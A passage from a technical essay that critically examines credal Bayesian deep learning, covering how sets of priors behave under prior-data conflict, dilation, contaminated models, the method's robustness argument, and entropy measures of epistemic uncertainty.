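| Anywhere from 2 to 8 | 0.456 to 0.544 (width 0.089) | 0.733 to 0.933 (width 0.200) |

If the strength is fixed, ten straight heads leave the same width as five heads and five tails, because all the priors move toward the data by the same proportion and the gap between them shrinks by a factor that depends only on $n_0$ and $n$. If the strength can vary, the priors move by different proportions. After ten heads, a weak prior with a guess of 0.6 moves to 0.933, while a strong prior with a guess of 0.4 moves only to 0.733.

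Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, give the general formula. Suppose that the guess runs from $\underline{y}_0$ to $\overline{y}_0$ and the strength from $\underline{n}_0$ to $\overline{n}_0$. Under a prior of strength $n_0$, the data get a weight of $w = n/(n_0 + n)$ in the posterior mean. This weight is smallest, $w_{\min}$, for the strongest prior and largest, $w_{\max}$, for the weakest. In an equivalent form of their formula, the width after updating is

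$$(1 - w_{\min})(\overline{y}_0 - \underline{y}_0) + d\,(w_{\max} - w_{\min})$$

where $d$ is the distance from $\bar{y}$ to the nearest prior guess. Only the term with $d$ responds to conflict, and it vanishes if the strength has a single value. For ten heads, $d$ is 0.4 and the term adds 0.111 to the 0.089. The effect is greatest when $n$ equals $\sqrt{\underline{n}_0 \overline{n}_0}$, which is 4 tosses here, and fades with large samples: after 1,000 straight heads the whole width is 0.004.

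In the coin example, the interval only returned to its original width of 0.2, but an interval can also become much wider than it started. Walter gives an example in which the prior guesses for an unknown mean range from 3 to 4 and ten observations average 8. If the prior strength is fixed at 5, the posterior means range from 6.33 to 6.67. If the strength can vary from 1 to 25, they range from 4.43 to 7.64, which is more than three times the width of the prior range. With varying strength, the union of the members' 95 percent intervals is 4.1 units long, compared with 1.6 when the observations average 4. With the strength fixed at 5, it is 1.3 units long in both cases.

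The CBDL claim that credal sets regulate themselves therefore holds only for some priors. For a normal prior, the strength is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Priors with different centers and a common width thus behave like the coin priors of fixed strength, and their credal set does not widen under conflict. Zero-centered priors with different widths give a set that does. For example, a single measurement of 10 with noise variance 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.10 under a prior with standard deviation 0.1, and of 9.0 under one with standard deviation 3, while a measurement of 0 gives 0 under both. The priors in *probly* for CIFAR-10 span the same standard deviations, so their credal set may also widen under conflict, but the analogy is loose because nobody measures a network's weights directly and many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

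Even the sensitive version has drawbacks. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) point out in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* that the range gains extra width as soon as the observed fraction falls outside the prior range, however few the tosses. A single toss gives a fraction of 0 or 1, so it always counts as a conflict here. A first toss of heads widens the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.47–0.73. They also object that the strength determines both how much weight the prior gets and how wide the answer is, so placing more trust in a prior that turns out to be right makes the conclusion less precise.

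Other shapes of prior set behave better. Walter and Coolen propose one, defined in different coordinates, that is shaped like a boat with a flat stern and gives extra precision when the prior and data agree especially well. But these designs are for models with a few parameters and exact formulas. Someone who picks a handful of priors for a neural network can't control the set's shape to a comparable degree.

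### A set of priors under task conflict

Task conflict is a harder test, because varying the prior leaves the assumption that causes the problem unchanged. In the two-task example, a single unit-variance prior gave a posterior centered on 0. If the prior mean can instead be anything from −1 to 1, the posterior mean, which is the prior mean divided by 101, ranges from −0.0099 to 0.0099. These posterior means span about 0.02, and each task's average is still about 20 posterior standard deviations from any of them. The span would be the same if the two tasks had agreed on +2.

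Varying the strength does not help either. Suppose it ranges from 1 to 10, so that the prior variance ranges from 1 down to 0.1. When the tasks contradict each other, the posterior means run from −0.09 to 0.09, a width of 0.18. When they agree on +2, the means run from 1.73 to 1.99, a width of 0.26. The set is narrower under conflict because the contradictory observations average 0, well inside the prior range, while the consistent ones average 2, outside it.

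The set reacts little when the observations from task 2 arrive, even though they conflict with its members' predictions of values near 2. By then the members' strengths run from 51 to 60, and priors of nearly equal strength move by nearly equal proportions. Updating each member by Bayes' rule also gives the same final set whatever the order of the tasks, so learning them one after another cannot preserve a disagreement that pooling the data would hide.

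The disagreement appears only if some members of the set treat the tasks differently. Posteriors fitted to each task separately would have means of 1.96 and −1.96, and their hull would span almost 4. A likelihood that allowed two means would also show the disagreement. Both approaches change the model or the way it uses the data, which adding more priors does not do.

### Starting from no information

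Using the set of all priors avoids an arbitrary choice of one, but it makes learning impossible. For every possible value of $\theta$, the set includes a prior that puts all its probability on that value. Bayes' rule leaves such a prior unchanged as long as the data are possible under it, so any region of parameter values keeps a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, no matter how much data arrive. Gong and Meng prove a similar result for a broad class of imprecise models, in which the generalized Bayes rule cannot update at all without prior information, however informative the data are.

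The usual reply is to start from near-ignorance. A near-ignorance set gives vacuous answers to the main questions before the data arrive but leaves out the priors that can't learn. The best-known example is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model for data in categories. For a coin, it allows every prior guess strictly between 0 and 1 but fixes the strength, for which Walley suggested 1 or 2. Before any tosses, the probability of heads runs from 0 to 1. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, it runs from

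$$\frac{s}{n + n_0} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{s + n_0}{n + n_0}$$

With a strength of 2, eight heads in ten tosses give a range from 0.67 to 0.83, and eighty heads in a hundred give 0.78 to 0.80. The designer still has to choose the strength, which determines how quickly the range narrows. Because the prior guesses cover everything between 0 and 1, the data cannot contradict all of them, so a set that expresses ignorance in this way can't also be used to detect prior-data conflict.

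This construction works because the probability of heads must lie between 0 and 1, whereas a network weight has no such limits. If the prior mean of a normal distribution can be any number and the prior strength is fixed, the posterior mean can also be any number. Walter describes a fix by Benavoli and Zaffalon for one-parameter models, which keeps the product $n_0 y_0$ within fixed bounds so that priors centered far from zero are also very weak. CBDL relies on a designer who can name a few plausible priors, and does not try to represent near-ignorance.

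### Dilation and constriction

Ordinary Bayesian learners can become less certain after a surprising observation. With a set of probabilities, the interval for an event can widen whatever the observation turns out to be, so that every possible new interval strictly contains the old one. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) calls this dilation.

Gong and Meng illustrate this widening with a clinical trial. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive different treatments, and a fair random draw decides who gets which. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more is exactly 1/2. Then the investigators announce the result of the draw. Nobody knows which treatment is better, so the probability that Oreta improves more, given the assignment, could be anything from 0 to 1. The opposite assignment would have given the same range.

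Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that free information is worth having before a final decision. Suppose that a bet costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if Oreta improves more. Before the announcement, its expected profit is 10 cents under every member of the set. Afterwards, someone who judges bets by their worst expected value will refuse it, because that value is now a loss of 40 cents. That person would do better to decide in advance and ignore the announcement. More generally, Augustin warns in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that with a set of priors, updating first and then choosing the best action may give a worse decision rule than choosing the whole rule beforehand. The two approaches agree when there is a single prior.

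Defenders of dilation reply that the original 1/2 concealed a gap in knowledge. It averaged over two assignments whose effects were unknown but exactly opposite, and the announcement removed the averaging. Dilation occurs only if there is such a gap, meaning that the set of priors leaves open some dependence between the event and the evidence. This explains the wider interval well, but it doesn't make refusing the bet any more profitable.

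A set of likelihoods can easily contain such a gap. For example, suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Under one likelihood, a positive test result has probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Under another, these numbers are reversed. Whether the test is positive or negative, the result moves the probability of the hypothesis from exactly 0.5 to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Dilation cannot occur with one likelihood and only two possible parameter values, because any observation moves both ends of the interval in the same direction.

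Constriction is the opposite of dilation: the interval narrows whatever is observed. Michele Caprio and Teddy Seidenfeld study it in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (2023), and Gong and Meng call it contraction. Routine constriction would be suspicious, since a learner who knew that every result would narrow the interval could narrow it without looking. The generalized Bayes rule never moves both ends inward for every result. The lowest prior probability that any member of the set gives the event is an average of that member's posterior probabilities over the possible results. At least one of those posteriors is therefore no higher than the prior, and for that result the lower bound does not rise. The same argument applies to the upper bound.

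Other rules do allow constriction. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, divides the largest probability of the event and the data together by the largest probability of the data. Gong and Meng apply it to an example from Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer is about to fight a wrestler and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin, and a witness to both reports only that the boxer won if and only if the coin landed heads. Dempster's rule moves the boxer's chance of winning from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 1/2, and would have done the same if the witness had reported a mismatch, even though nobody has learned anything about the fighters. The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance between 0 and 1, but it dilates the probability of heads from 1/2 to the same range. Neither result is entirely satisfactory, but the generalized Bayes rule at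 least avoids giving the boxer a precise chance that the evidence doesn't support.

### Priors that predicted badly

Critics also often complain that the generalized Bayes rule never discards a prior for predicting badly. In the coin example, the range after ten straight heads was 0.733 to 0.933. The prior that produced the upper end, with strength 2 and guess 0.6, gave ten heads a probability of 15.9 percent. The prior that produced the lower end, with strength 8 and guess 0.4, gave it 0.46 percent, about 34 times less. An ordinary Bayesian who began with equal confidence in these two priors would now put 97 percent of the weight on the better one and predict heads with probability 0.93, whereas the generalized Bayes rule still uses both priors to set the range.

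Walter reports that several researchers have therefore suggested using the data to reduce the set. A radical version keeps only the priors under which the data were most probable, and a milder one drops priors whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold. Here the radical version would leave the single answer of 0.933, with no sign that the data had contradicted the prior range. The extra width in the table exists because the set still contains the strong prior that predicted the data badly, so a designer who discards all such priors can't expect the set to widen under prior-data conflict.

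The main argument for keeping them is that enough data will correct every prior that responds to it. This holds for a coin, where the width falls to 0.004 after 1,000 heads, but a large neural network's prior may still matter after training. And if the likelihood is wrong, the priors may all converge on the same mistake, as they did with the two tasks.

### Contaminated priors and likelihoods

Finitely generated sets hedge only against the alternatives that the designer thought of. Another approach starts from one standard model and allows a limited departure from it in any direction. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features* (Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to random-feature regression, a simple relative of neural networks. The first layer has random weights that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the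 output weights. With a normal prior on the output weights and normal noise, the posterior predictive distribution is also normal and has an exact formula.

They replace the prior $P$ with the set of all mixtures $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q$, where $Q$ can be any distribution, and do the same for the likelihood with a separate weight $\eta$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an event with prior probability 0.5 gets bounds of 0.45 and 0.55. Their update rule multiplies the lowest prior probability by the lowest likelihood and divides by the highest probability of the data. It is more pessimistic than Walley's generalized Bayes rule, in that its lower bounds are never above those of Walley's rule. They leave the question of its coherence to future work.

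The main result concerns the prediction for a new input. If $p$ is the standard model's predictive density, the lower and upper predictive densities satisfy

$$\underline{p}(\tilde{y}) \le (1-\eta)\, p(\tilde{y}), \qquad \overline{p}(\tilde{y}) \ge (1-\eta)\, p(\tilde{y}) + \eta\, u(\tilde{y})$$

where $u$ is any probability density. When the contamination is moderate, contaminating the prior and the likelihood has roughly the same effect as contaminating the prediction directly. This suggests an easy way to approximate the imprecise highest density region: take the standard model's interval at the higher level $(1-\alpha)/(1-\eta)$. For a 95 percent region and $\eta = 0.02$, that means the ordinary 96.9 percent interval, which is about 10 percent wider. At $\eta = 0.05$ the required level reaches 100 percent and the interval becomes the whole line.

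The inequality implies that the exact region is at least as long as the approximate interval, so the interval may be too short to have the stated lower probability. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues recommend setting $\eta$ to the smallest value that gives the desired coverage on labeled calibration data, where possible. When neither such data nor outside knowledge about the misspecification is available, they recommend reporting results for a range of $\eta$ values.

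They also study double descent, in which test error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of training examples, then falls again as more features are added. Their bounds on the predictive variance are rescaled copies of the standard variance, so the peak stays in the same place. When they added large errors to a share $\eta$ of the training labels in a simulation, the peak grew with $\eta$ but did not move.

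The simplified bound does not respond to conflict in the data, because its factor $1-\eta$ is fixed by the analyst's choice of $\eta$. The exact expression in the proof does depend on how well the standard model predicted the training data. If that model gave them a very low probability, the contamination terms dominate the denominator, and the lower predictive density falls far below $(1-\eta)\,p$. However, those terms include $\epsilon$ times the highest likelihood that any setting of the weights achieves. In a model with many weights, this maximum can exceed the average likelihood under the prior by many orders of magnitude even without a conflict, so the exact bound could be nearly vacuous for ordinary data.

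## Credal Bayesian deep learning: the procedure and its robustness argument

In CBDL, the designer lists several priors and several likelihoods and trains a BNN for every combination, rather than contaminating one standard model. The method then keeps the networks' predictions separate instead of averaging them.

### From priors and architectures to a set of predictions

The designer begins with $K$ priors over the weights. In their example, Caprio and colleagues use independent normal distributions centered on a vector of all negative numbers, all zeros or all positive numbers, which represent a negative bias, no bias and a positive bias in the weights. The variance is 3 or 7. They count five priors, but three centers and two variances make six.

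In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) use long sampling runs to show that priors over weights and surplus parameters together reshape the posterior. The choice of prior therefore matters, although they report that researchers commonly doubt such priors mean anything. Their results don't show a designer which priors are reasonable.

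The designer also chooses $S$ likelihoods. In classification, the likelihood of a label is the probability the network outputs for it, so in practice choosing several likelihoods means choosing several architectures, such as networks of different widths.

Training covers all $K \times S$ pairs. For prior $k$ and architecture $s$, variational inference gives an approximate posterior $\check{P}_{k,s}$. When a new input arrives, each trained network produces its own predictive distribution in the usual way. With two priors and two architectures, the result for one photograph might be:

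| Prior | Architecture | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Small | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Narrow | Large | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Wide | Small | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wide | Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The convex hull of these four distributions is the predictive credal set. It gives "cat" a probability between 0.40 and 0.70. The program uses this set to calculate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It also calculates a prediction region, which is the union of the four networks' highest density regions. A user who needs a single label can take the one with the highest lower probability, here "cat".

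Caprio and colleagues assume that all $K \times S$ distributions are corners of their hull, and leave a procedure for finding the true corners to future work. The assumption often fails for predictions. With two classes, for instance, the hull is an interval and has at most two corners, however many networks the designer trains. The redundant points inside the hull do not change the bounds on probabilities.

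The computation required grows with the number of priors times the number of likelihoods. The recommended two to five of each require training 4 to 25 BNNs. With 20 draws of the weights per network, each new input needs 80 to 500 forward passes, compared with 20 for a single BNN. The networks can train in parallel, but the total computation stays the same. Caprio and colleagues call this step the bottleneck and recommend ordinary non-Bayesian training to anyone whose priority is speed.

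They also derive a shortcut and decide against it. Let $\overline{L}(\theta)$ and $\underline{L}(\theta)$ be the largest and smallest likelihood that any member of the set gives the data at $\theta$. Then, under some technical conditions on the sets, the upper posterior probability of an event $A$ satisfies

$$\overline{P}(A \mid D) \le \frac{\sup_P \int_A \overline{L}\, dP}{\sup_P \int_A \overline{L}\, dP + \inf_P \int_{A^c} \underline{L}\, dP}$$

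where $A^c$ is the complement of $A$ and $P$ ranges over the priors. One calculation would replace $K \times S$ of them. But the designer would have to check the conditions and evaluate integrals over all the weights, and the bound is exact only if the upper prior probability has a further property, concavity. It could also be very loose, since it uses the most favorable likelihood at every point inside $A$ and the least favorable one everywhere else.

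### In what sense the ensemble is infinite

The infinite ensemble that Caprio and colleagues describe consists of the trained networks and all their weighted averages. To sample from one of these averages, a program would pick a trained network at random, with fixed probabilities, and then draw weights from that network's posterior. The averages need no training of their own, and they don't widen the range of probabilities for any event. They can widen the range of other quantities, such as entropy. If one network is certain of "cat" and another is certain of "dog", both predictions have zero entropy, but their equal average has high entropy.

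The infinite ensemble consists of blends of $K \times S$ trained networks, so it covers no weight settings that those networks missed. Training with intermediate priors would not produce the additional members. Under exact inference, a half-and-half mixture of two priors leads to a mixture of the two posteriors. But variational inference with independent Gaussians would return a single Gaussian for the mixed prior, and the hull of several different Gaussians contains no Gaussian apart from its corners.

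Bayesian model averaging uses the same ingredients differently. It gives each combination a probability $Q_{k,s}$ and merges them into one distribution:

$$P^{\star} = \sum_{k,s} Q_{k,s}\, \check{P}_{k,s}$$

Usually, $Q_{k,s}$ is proportional to the combination's initial probability times the probability it assigned to the training data. In the example, equal weights give "cat" a probability of 0.55. If the wide prior with the large architecture gets 99 percent of the weight and the other three combinations share the rest equally, the probability is 0.40. CBDL reports 0.40 to 0.70 in both cases. The average always lies within the credal set. A CBDL user sees disagreement that averaging would hide, but loses the evidence about which combinations predicted the data well.

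According to the preprint's abstract, CBDL handles uncertainty better than other methods, including Bayesian model averaging. The experiments do not include model averaging as a baseline, and Caprio and colleagues dropped the claim about it from the published abstract. They explain that proper averaging would require Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full dataset, which takes too much computation for networks with millions of weights, and that other researchers have found averaging unreliable when the inputs change. These are good reasons not to attempt exact averaging, but a rough comparison would have taken little computation, because the formula above needs no further training once the $K \times S$ approximate posteriors exist.

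Daniel Lassiter raises a related objection. He argues that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which puts a probability distribution over the candidate priors, represents ignorance better than a credal set, and he considers it arbitrary to exclude some priors from the set so that learning remains possible. Caprio and colleagues reply that all inference needs assumptions, and give the example that nobody analyzing a coin toss includes the possibility that the coin disappears down a crack in the floor. This is a fair defense of limiting the set, but it equally defends choosing a convenient distribution over priors. Their stronger point is that a hierarchical model still ends in one distribution, which brings back the difficulty of using a single distribution to express ignorance.

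### When variational inference hides the disagreement

The approximation in the training step can remove the differences between posteriors that CBDL is supposed to preserve. In an example from Caprio and colleagues, three priors and one likelihood give three different exact posteriors, but all three have the same closest member in the simple family. The approximate credal set is then a single point, and the user sees no epistemic uncertainty. Caprio and colleagues call this outcome theoretically possible but highly unlikely in practice.

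For example, suppose that two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1.67, with a correlation of 0.8 under one prior and −0.8 under another. The probability that their sum exceeds 3 is 0.17 under the first prior and 0.002 under the second. Variational inference with independent Gaussians ignores the correlation and gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, so the estimated probability is 0.017 under both priors.

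The priors in the paper's example are less vulnerable. In a linear model with normal noise, two independent normal priors with different centers or variances always lead to different approximations. Exact coincidences should therefore be rare, as Caprio and colleagues expect, but near-coincidences are a more realistic danger in neural networks, whose posteriors often have several peaks. Suppose a weight's posterior has narrow peaks at −2 and +2, and the positive peak holds 30 percent of the probability under one prior and 70 percent under another. The probability that the weight is positive should then range from 0.3 to 0.7. If both training runs start near +2, both will probably settle there and put that probability close to 1. If one run settles at each peak, the range becomes 0 to 1. The set's width can thus depend on where training starts, and different starting points could make a set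 look wide even if all the priors were the same.

Caprio and colleagues suggest three remedies: a different simple family, a measure of closeness other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or another technique such as the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a peak of the posterior. Each helps in some cases. A family that allows correlations would separate the two posteriors for the pair of weights, but storing the correlations is impractical even for a small network. Changing only the divergence would not separate them, because an independent Gaussian centered on zero is equally close to both. When a posterior has separate peaks, a Laplace approximation describes only one of them, as variational inference does. A designer can easily notice when all the approximations coincide, but has no comparable way to notice when they differ and the set is still much too narrow.

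### What the robustness argument establishes

Caprio and colleagues argue that CBDL is more robust than a single BNN when the prior or likelihood is wrong. For likelihoods, the argument has four premises:

1. A true data-generating distribution $L^o$ exists.
2. A designer who trained a single BNN would use some likelihood $L$, and this differs from $L^o$.
3. A designer who used CBDL would include $L$ among the corners of the likelihood set.
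4. The distance from $L^o$ to the set is at most its distance to $L$.

The last premise is their Proposition 8. For a set $\mathcal{P}$, a true distribution $\Psi$ and any measure of distance $d$,

$$d(\mathcal{P}, \Psi) := \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} d(P, \Psi) \le d(P', \Psi) \quad \text{for every } P' \in \mathcal{P}$$

The infimum is the greatest lower bound of all the distances, so none of them can be below it, just as no shop in a town is closer than the nearest one. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge in footnote 17 that the proposition holds for any function because it "essentially only applies the definition of the infimum". Their extension to distributions on spaces of different dimensions holds for the same reason.

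The inequality holds for any set of distributions, however badly chosen, and adding a distribution to the set never increases its distance from the truth. The set of all distributions is at distance zero from every possible truth, but it only bounds the probability of each uncertain event between 0 and 1. If robustness meant only a small distance from the truth, this useless set would be the most robust.

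A user also doesn't know which member is nearest the truth. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3, a single BNN gives 0.4, and CBDL's set contains this network and another that gives 0.9. The set is as close to the truth as the single BNN, but someone who takes its midpoint, 0.65, is off by 0.35 instead of 0.1. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast or decision based on the set will be better.

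For prediction regions, however, the nearest member can help without anyone identifying it. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the nearest member $P^*$ and the truth $\Psi$ give to any event. If every member of the predictive set gives a region $R$ a probability of at least 0.95, then

$$\Psi(R) \ge P^*(R) - \delta \ge 0.95 - \delta$$

If the nearest member is within 0.02 of the truth, the region has a true probability of at least 0.93. For the region of a single BNN that is 0.15 away, the guarantee is only 0.80. This advantage is real, but part of it comes from size. The CBDL region is a union that includes the single network's region, so it covers the correct output whenever that network's region does. A fairer test would widen the single network's region to the same size and compare how often each contains the correct output. The designer also cannot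 calculate $\delta$, because that would require knowing the truth.

The guarantee depends on the distance between *predictive* distributions, whereas the paper's argument starts from priors and likelihoods. Caprio and colleagues connect the two by noting that if the correct prior and likelihood belong to their sets, the correct posterior belongs to the posterior set. A correct prior over network weights is hard to define, since many settings of the weights compute the same function. The argument also fails under variational inference, because a set of approximate posteriors may leave out the correct posterior even when the exact set contains it.

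They also apply the proposition directly to the approximate posteriors, and conclude that credal sets lead to better approximations than a single BNN or an ensemble that merges several BNNs into one. The inequality shows only that the set is no farther from the correct posterior than any of its members. It does not cover their main regression baseline, an averaged ensemble that fits one normal distribution to all the networks' predictions, because that distribution generally lies outside the hull. For example, two networks that predict $\mathcal{N}(-2, 1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$ give an averaged ensemble of $\mathcal{N}(0, 9)$ under the paper's formula. If the true distribution is $\mathcal{N}(0, 9)$, the averaged ensemble matches it exactly and no member of the credal set does.

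The third premise also favors CBDL, because it requires the single network to be one of the $K \times S$ networks. A designer with the resources to train 25 networks could instead train one larger or better-tuned BNN outside the credal set.

### Training data from two sources

Caprio and colleagues extend the argument to a training set that comes partly from one distribution, $L_1^o$, and partly from another, $L_2^o$. A single BNN with the correct likelihood for the first part would have the wrong one for the second. They say that a credal set avoids this problem because it either contains both distributions or is at least as close to each of them as the single likelihood is.

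It does not help much to be close to each source separately if no single network models both. Each of the $K \times S$ posteriors applies one likelihood to the whole dataset, so a weighted average of them represents uncertainty only about which source produced all the data. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes Bayesian model averaging as "soft model selection", which assumes that a single model generated all the data. CBDL makes the same assumption, although it does not weight the posteriors.

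The earlier example of an instrument with an unknown offset shows how badly this can go wrong. The likelihood set contains the correct model for each half of the 100 measurements, so its distance from both sources is zero. Yet the posteriors at the two corners are centered on −1.98 and +1.98, while the true value of $\theta$ is 0.

These posteriors are far apart, but they give nearly the same predictions. Under one, $\theta$ is about −1.98 and the offset is +2, so the predicted mean of the next measurement is near 0.02. Under the other, it is near −0.02. Both predictive distributions are bell curves around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, although the measurements cluster around −2 and +2. The 95 percent prediction region, from about −1.99 to 1.99, misses half of them. CBDL measures uncertainty on the predictive set, so it would report almost no epistemic uncertainty here.

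A designer who suspects that the data come from two sources can do better with a likelihood that mixes the sources observation by observation. Its predictions would have two peaks here. If the designer knows which source each example came from, they can use that source's likelihood for it. Neither approach requires a credal set, though either could supply extra corners for one.

In practice, the likelihoods in CBDL are architectures, which have no reason to correspond one-to-one with sources. Suppose half of the annotators label a certain kind of image "cat" and the other half label it "dog". With enough examples, any flexible classifier will learn to give each label a probability of about 0.5, whatever its prior and architecture. The networks give similar predictions, so the credal set is narrow. The resulting prediction is correct for a randomly chosen annotator, but the user cannot tell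 from it that two groups disagree systematically.

### Whether the sets regulate themselves

Caprio and colleagues also say that credal sets "self-regulate", meaning that when the prior and likelihood conflict, the posterior and predictive sets widen, which raises the measured uncertainty. If this always happened, users could treat a wide set as a warning that the priors were badly chosen.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* cites a single source here, a diagnostic from *Being an informed Bayesian* (Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, 2014). It measures how many observations a prior is worth compared with a baseline prior that contains little information. As data accumulate, this number stays roughly constant if the prior doesn't conflict with the data, and falls, sometimes below zero, if it does. For example, by the large-sample formula in *Being an informed Bayesian*, a prior that is nominally worth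 as much as the data but is centered three prior standard deviations from the truth cancels about a third of the information in the data. The diagnostic is useful for detecting a bad prior, but it compares the uncertainty within two posteriors. It doesn't measure how far apart the posteriors in a set are, so it doesn't support the claim that the set widens.

Walter and Coolen's results are more directly relevant to the claim. They show that sets of standard priors widen under conflict only if the priors differ in strength. To apply this to the priors in the CBDL example, suppose that someone measures a single weight directly, with noise variance 1, and that the three prior centers are −1, 0 and +1. The table gives the width of the range of posterior means.

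| Data | All priors with variance 3 | Priors with variances 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement of 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One measurement of 10 | 0.50 | 1.63 |
| 100 measurements averaging 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 measurements averaging 10 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

The two variances make the set's width respond to conflict, so the claim holds for this choice of priors. If only the centers varied, the width would not respond. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) gives an example with component lifetimes in which two surprising observations shift the set but leave it about as wide as before. After 100 measurements, even the set with two variances is much narrower than the posterior standard deviation of 0.10, so a user would hardly notice the warning.

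The claim is weaker when the likelihood causes the conflict. In the instrument example, the two predictions were centered on 0.02 and −0.02. If all 100 measurements had averaged +2, with no conflict between sources, the predictions would have been centered on 2.00 and 1.96. The gap is 0.04 in both cases, so the width of the predictive set does not indicate whether the sources conflict.

Caprio and colleagues report that other researchers have used CBDL to solve conflicts between priors and likelihoods, and cite the poster by Marquardt and colleagues. The poster claims less, presenting its two-prior experiment as an outlook on how credal sets could help. The merged region was wider where the networks disagreed, but the two priors had equal variances, which produce no extra width in the simple models. A test of self-regulation would also train networks with the same two priors on a second dataset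 that agreed with the zero-centered prior, and check whether the merged region became narrower.

Even if the set widened under conflict, its width would be hard to interpret, because things like scarce data, an unusual input or training runs that settled at different peaks could also widen it. CBDL does not provide a normal width for comparison. A designer who wants to detect prior-data conflict could check each prior separately with a diagnostic like that of Reimherr and colleagues, but repeating its posterior calculations for a neural network would take a lot of computation.

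## Measuring ambiguity in a credal prediction and acting on it

For each new input, CBDL produces a set of predictive distributions. A user needs something simpler, such as a number that measures the uncertainty, a short list of likely outputs or a single decision.

### Entropy within the set

Caprio and colleagues measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a distribution's outcome is harder to predict. For a distribution $P$ over a finite number of classes, it is

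$$H(P) = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

Entropy is measured here in bits. A certain outcome has zero entropy and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. For a credal set, total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any member, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, and a second network gives the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but their average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Total uncertainty is therefore 1 bit, of which 0.29 is aleatoric and 0.71 is epistemic.

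In this example the lowest entropy is at the extreme elements and the highest is inside the set. For an average of $k$ distributions with weights $\beta_j$,

$$\sum_j \beta_j H(P_j) \;\le\; H\Big(\sum_j \beta_j P_j\Big) \;\le\; \sum_j \beta_j H(P_j) + \log_2 k$$

The first inequality means that averaging never lowers the entropy below that of the most predictable extreme element, so a program can find the minimum by checking only the networks. The second inequality limits how much averaging can raise the entropy. One can sample from the average by picking a network at random and then drawing a label from its prediction, and the choice among $k$ networks adds at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

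With $K$ priors and $S$ architectures, let $D$ be the highest entropy among the $K \times S$ networks minus the lowest. The epistemic uncertainty of the whole set lies between $D$ and $D + \log_2(K \times S)$. CBDL returns these bounds, which can be very loose. In the cat-and-dog example, $D$ is zero because both networks are equally confident, so the bounds are 0 and 1 bit. With four networks, the bounds are 2 bits apart, even though no distribution over two classes has more than 1 bit of entropy.

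In their image experiments, Caprio and colleagues use $D$ to measure epistemic uncertainty. They argue that this is enough because the upper bound differs from $D$ by a constant, so both follow the same trend as the images get noisier. But the true value can change while the bounds stay the same. If two networks both give "cat" 0.95 and one then switches to 0.05, the true epistemic uncertainty increases from 0 to 0.71 bits while $D$ stays at zero.

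For classification, a standard optimizer can maximize the entropy of the average directly, without the bounds. This entropy is a concave function of the weights $\beta_j$, so any local maximum is also the global one. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that the optimizer must run again for every prediction. In their tests on 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the optimization took about 9 seconds per test set on average. That may be too slow for a large system, but it is manageable for most experiments.

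Entropy is harder to interpret when the output is continuous. A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has an entropy of 2.05 bits, and one with standard deviation 0.1 has −1.27 bits. Changing the unit from centimeters to meters lowers the "aleatoric uncertainty" by 6.6 bits without changing the prediction. The epistemic uncertainty, which is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy, does not depend on the unit, but it largely fails to reflect how far apart the predictions are. For two normal predictions of equal width, it is about 1 bit whether their centers are 10 or 1,000 standard deviations apart.

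Even with two classes, the entropy difference can be a poor guide to how much the members disagree. The table gives the measures in bits for several ranges of the probability of "cat".

| Range for "cat" | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Difference | $D$, from the two endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
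| 0 to 0.1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 contains the range from 0.5 to 0.9 and is twice as wide, yet the exact entropy difference is the same for both. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nested sets can have equal entropies. The exact difference never decreases when a set grows, whereas $D$ falls from 0.53 to 0 when the range from 0.5 to 0.9 is widened to 0.1 to 0.9. The last two ranges are equally wide, but one has about 65 times the entropy difference of the other.

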